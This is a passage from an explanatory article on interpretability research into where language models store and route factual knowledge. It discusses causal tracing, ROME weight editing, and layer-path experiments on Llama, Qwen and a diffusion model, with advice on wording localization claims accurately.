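Someone who patched only the final token might conclude that Qwen2.5-3B doesn't represent which country the question is about until layer 32. Agarwal calls this delayed routing rather than delayed knowledge, because the entity's token held the information from the start. The opposite mistake would be to conclude that the entity's token has lost the information because patching it fails in late layers. The information may already have been copied to the final position.

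### Why edits don't confirm the location

Meng and colleagues tested their claim by editing the model's weights. They treated the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it. Their method, ROME, replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps preserve other memories, and Λ is a vector chosen so that W′k equals the new value. After the edit, the model might place the Space Needle in Paris. On average, edits around layer 18 generalized best to rephrased prompts. This layer was inside the range identified by causal tracing, which the researchers took as confirmation. The follow-up paper *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in GPT-J.

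Tracing and editing results can agree on average even when they don't agree for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each of them at nine different layers. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

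The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. But most of that variation probably comes from the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. What the last MLP writes at the subject's token cannot reach the final position, because no attention layer follows. At layer 6 the average score was 99%, which left little variation for the tracing effect to predict.

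However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, other editing methods and another model. They also changed the task, for example to erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, as causal tracing does, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

Their explanation is "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The late handover suggests why many layers could. If the final position reads the subject's token mainly in the upper layers, an MLP at any earlier layer can write a new answer at the subject's token before that happens. The edit only has to outweigh the old fact, not remove it. Its success shows that the edited layer can influence the answer, but not that the layer stored the original fact.

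An edit may also leave the same knowledge intact elsewhere. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", require separate edits.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for edits to activations. In one case they describe, the evidence from editing looked strong, but the best possible edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behavior.

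### A state that is sufficient only with its history

Hochman and colleagues found more than one working set of layers for most facts. They also tested how much the answer depends on earlier states at the entity's tokens. They selected 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

Their first operation, lock, finds the layer after which the entity's tokens need no more processing:

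1. Run the prompt and take the vectors at the entity's tokens after some layer ℓ.
2. In a new run, leave everything up to layer ℓ unchanged, then insert those same vectors at the entity's tokens at every later layer.
3. Find the lowest ℓ at which the model still answers "German".

This layer was on average 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The state at the entity's tokens after this layer can be called the sufficient state, although the test leaves all earlier states intact.

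The second operation, isolate, tests which of the earlier layers are necessary:

1. Run a counterfactual prompt with the same number of tokens, such as the one about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English".
2. Choose a candidate set of layers, say 4 and 8. Feed Merkel's initial vectors into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 into layer 8.
3. At every skipped layer, insert the vectors from the Gates run at the entity's tokens. Any other position that reads them there receives information about Gates.
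4. Keep the candidate set if the model still answers "German".

The search starts from the initial vectors and at each step jumps to the highest layer that still works, until it reaches the sufficient state. The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as one step. About a third of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

The researchers then tested whether the sufficient state was still enough without the earlier states at the entity's tokens. They inserted it at all later layers, as lock does, but replaced those earlier states with the ones from the counterfactual run. The table shows how often the model lost the right answer in this test and two related ones.

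| Earlier states at the entity's tokens | Later states at the entity's tokens | Failures in Llama | Failures in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Sufficient state | 44.5% | 56.05% |
| Merkel's, along the path | Counterfactual | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Sufficient state | Sufficient state | 37.0% | 62.65% |

The sufficient state gave the right answer by definition when the earlier states were intact. It often failed when the earlier states were counterfactual, although the later vectors at the entity's tokens were the same. The patch had overwritten all the later states at those tokens, so the earlier states could affect the output only through early copying, in which other positions had copied information from them before the patch began.

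The failures may have occurred because the other positions depended on something in Merkel's earlier states, or because the information they had received about Gates competed with the right answer. The last row of the table is evidence that competition isn't the full explanation, because that test included no information about Gates. But the test also put a state from around layer 5 or 8 into the first layers, which never normally receive such input.

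The second row shows that the early reads weren't enough by themselves. When the later states came from the Gates run, the model almost never gave the right answer, even though other positions had already read from Merkel's path.

Hochman and colleagues also tested each layer of the path separately. They gave the layer counterfactual input at the entity's tokens but restored its correct output there. If the answer was still right, other positions didn't need to read the entity at that layer. In 50.1% of Llama's paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, other positions did need to read it at one or more layers. In about 15% of all paths, they needed to read it as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the model could hardly have retrieved the fact by then. The other positions may have been copying the entity's name.

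These failure rates don't mean that half of all ordinary patches in early layers miss an important copy. Agarwal's patches at the entity's token in Llama-3-8B worked in at least 90% of cases well past layer 5. His prompts were simpler, and his patches let later layers continue to process the new entity, whereas Hochman and colleagues froze the earliest state that was just good enough. A stronger state can probably outweigh what other positions read earlier.

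The researchers looked for alternative paths by letting the search continue past the sufficient state, up to the last layer. They found one for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. On average, the alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 in Llama and layer 18.06 in Qwen.

The depth of the alternatives depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead of counterfactual vectors, the alternatives ended at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen, although their lengths changed little. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier. The search also prioritizes the longest possible jumps, which biases it toward late layers. The researchers say it's unclear whether models use these deeper layers in normal runs or whether the layers are unused remnants of training.

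### Wording the claims more accurately

A study can miss a real site. In GPT-2 XL, no single MLP had much effect, although groups did. An average can also hide exceptions at other positions. Meng and colleagues found that the model recalled the maker of "Windows Media Player" mainly at "Windows", and the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" mainly at "Mitsubishi". Their results support the claim that restoring the last subject token after layer 15 recovers about half of the effect on average over the prompts they tested, but they don't show that the other tokens of the name are irrelevant.

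The components important for factual recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token. It also argues that freezing components, as Meng and colleagues did, doesn't suppress the influence of attention enough. A claim about middle MLPs should therefore name the model and the method used to isolate the MLPs.

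**A claimed location can be too early.** Lock suggests that after about layer 5, the entity's tokens in Llama usually need no further processing, provided that their earlier states stay intact. Other positions had already read those earlier states, and the locked state often failed without them, so it is less accurate to say that Llama has finished retrieving the fact by about layer 5.

Missing an earlier copy can lead a researcher to place information too late in the network. In Llama-3-8B, patching the final token often changes which entity the answer is about, starting at about layer 20. To claim that the model first identifies the entity at that layer, a researcher would also have to rule out earlier copies, and patches at the entity's own token show that there is one.

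A part of a network that passes on a fact can look like the part that stores it. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden tokens and can attend in both directions. They hid the subject, then restored its activations in windows of ten layers. The effect peaked at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25, which might suggest that facts are stored in two places. But when they restored one layer at a time, only the attention in layer 0 had a clear effect, and no MLP recovered more than about 0.03.

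They tested how the two ranges were related by restoring one while holding the other at its values from the run with the hidden subject. Restoring the early range alone recovered 0.946 of the effect, but restoring it while holding the late range at those values recovered only 0.019. So no copy at other positions could produce the answer without the subject's late states.

Restoring the late range recovered 1.012 whether or not the early range was blocked. This second result adds no evidence, because the early states already had their blocked values in that run. Guo and colleagues call the early range the source of the fact and the late range a conduit. The first result supports calling the late range a conduit, but it can't show that the early range is the source, because restoring the early range also restores the subject's name. Better evidence for the source is that restoring only the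 MLP outputs recovered 0.917 in the early range and 0.207 in the late one. A safe claim about the late range is that information the answer needs passes through the subject's tokens in layers 18 to 25.

One sufficient set can look like the only one. If a set of layers or positions produces the right answer, and removing any member breaks it, each member is necessary only within that set. Hochman and colleagues combined the beginning of an original path with the end of an alternative one, which produced another working path for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Such a search supports the claim that these layers are enough to produce the answer under this intervention, and that none of them can be left out of this set. Claiming that the model retrieves the fact there would also require evidence that normal runs depend on these layers and not on one of the alternatives.
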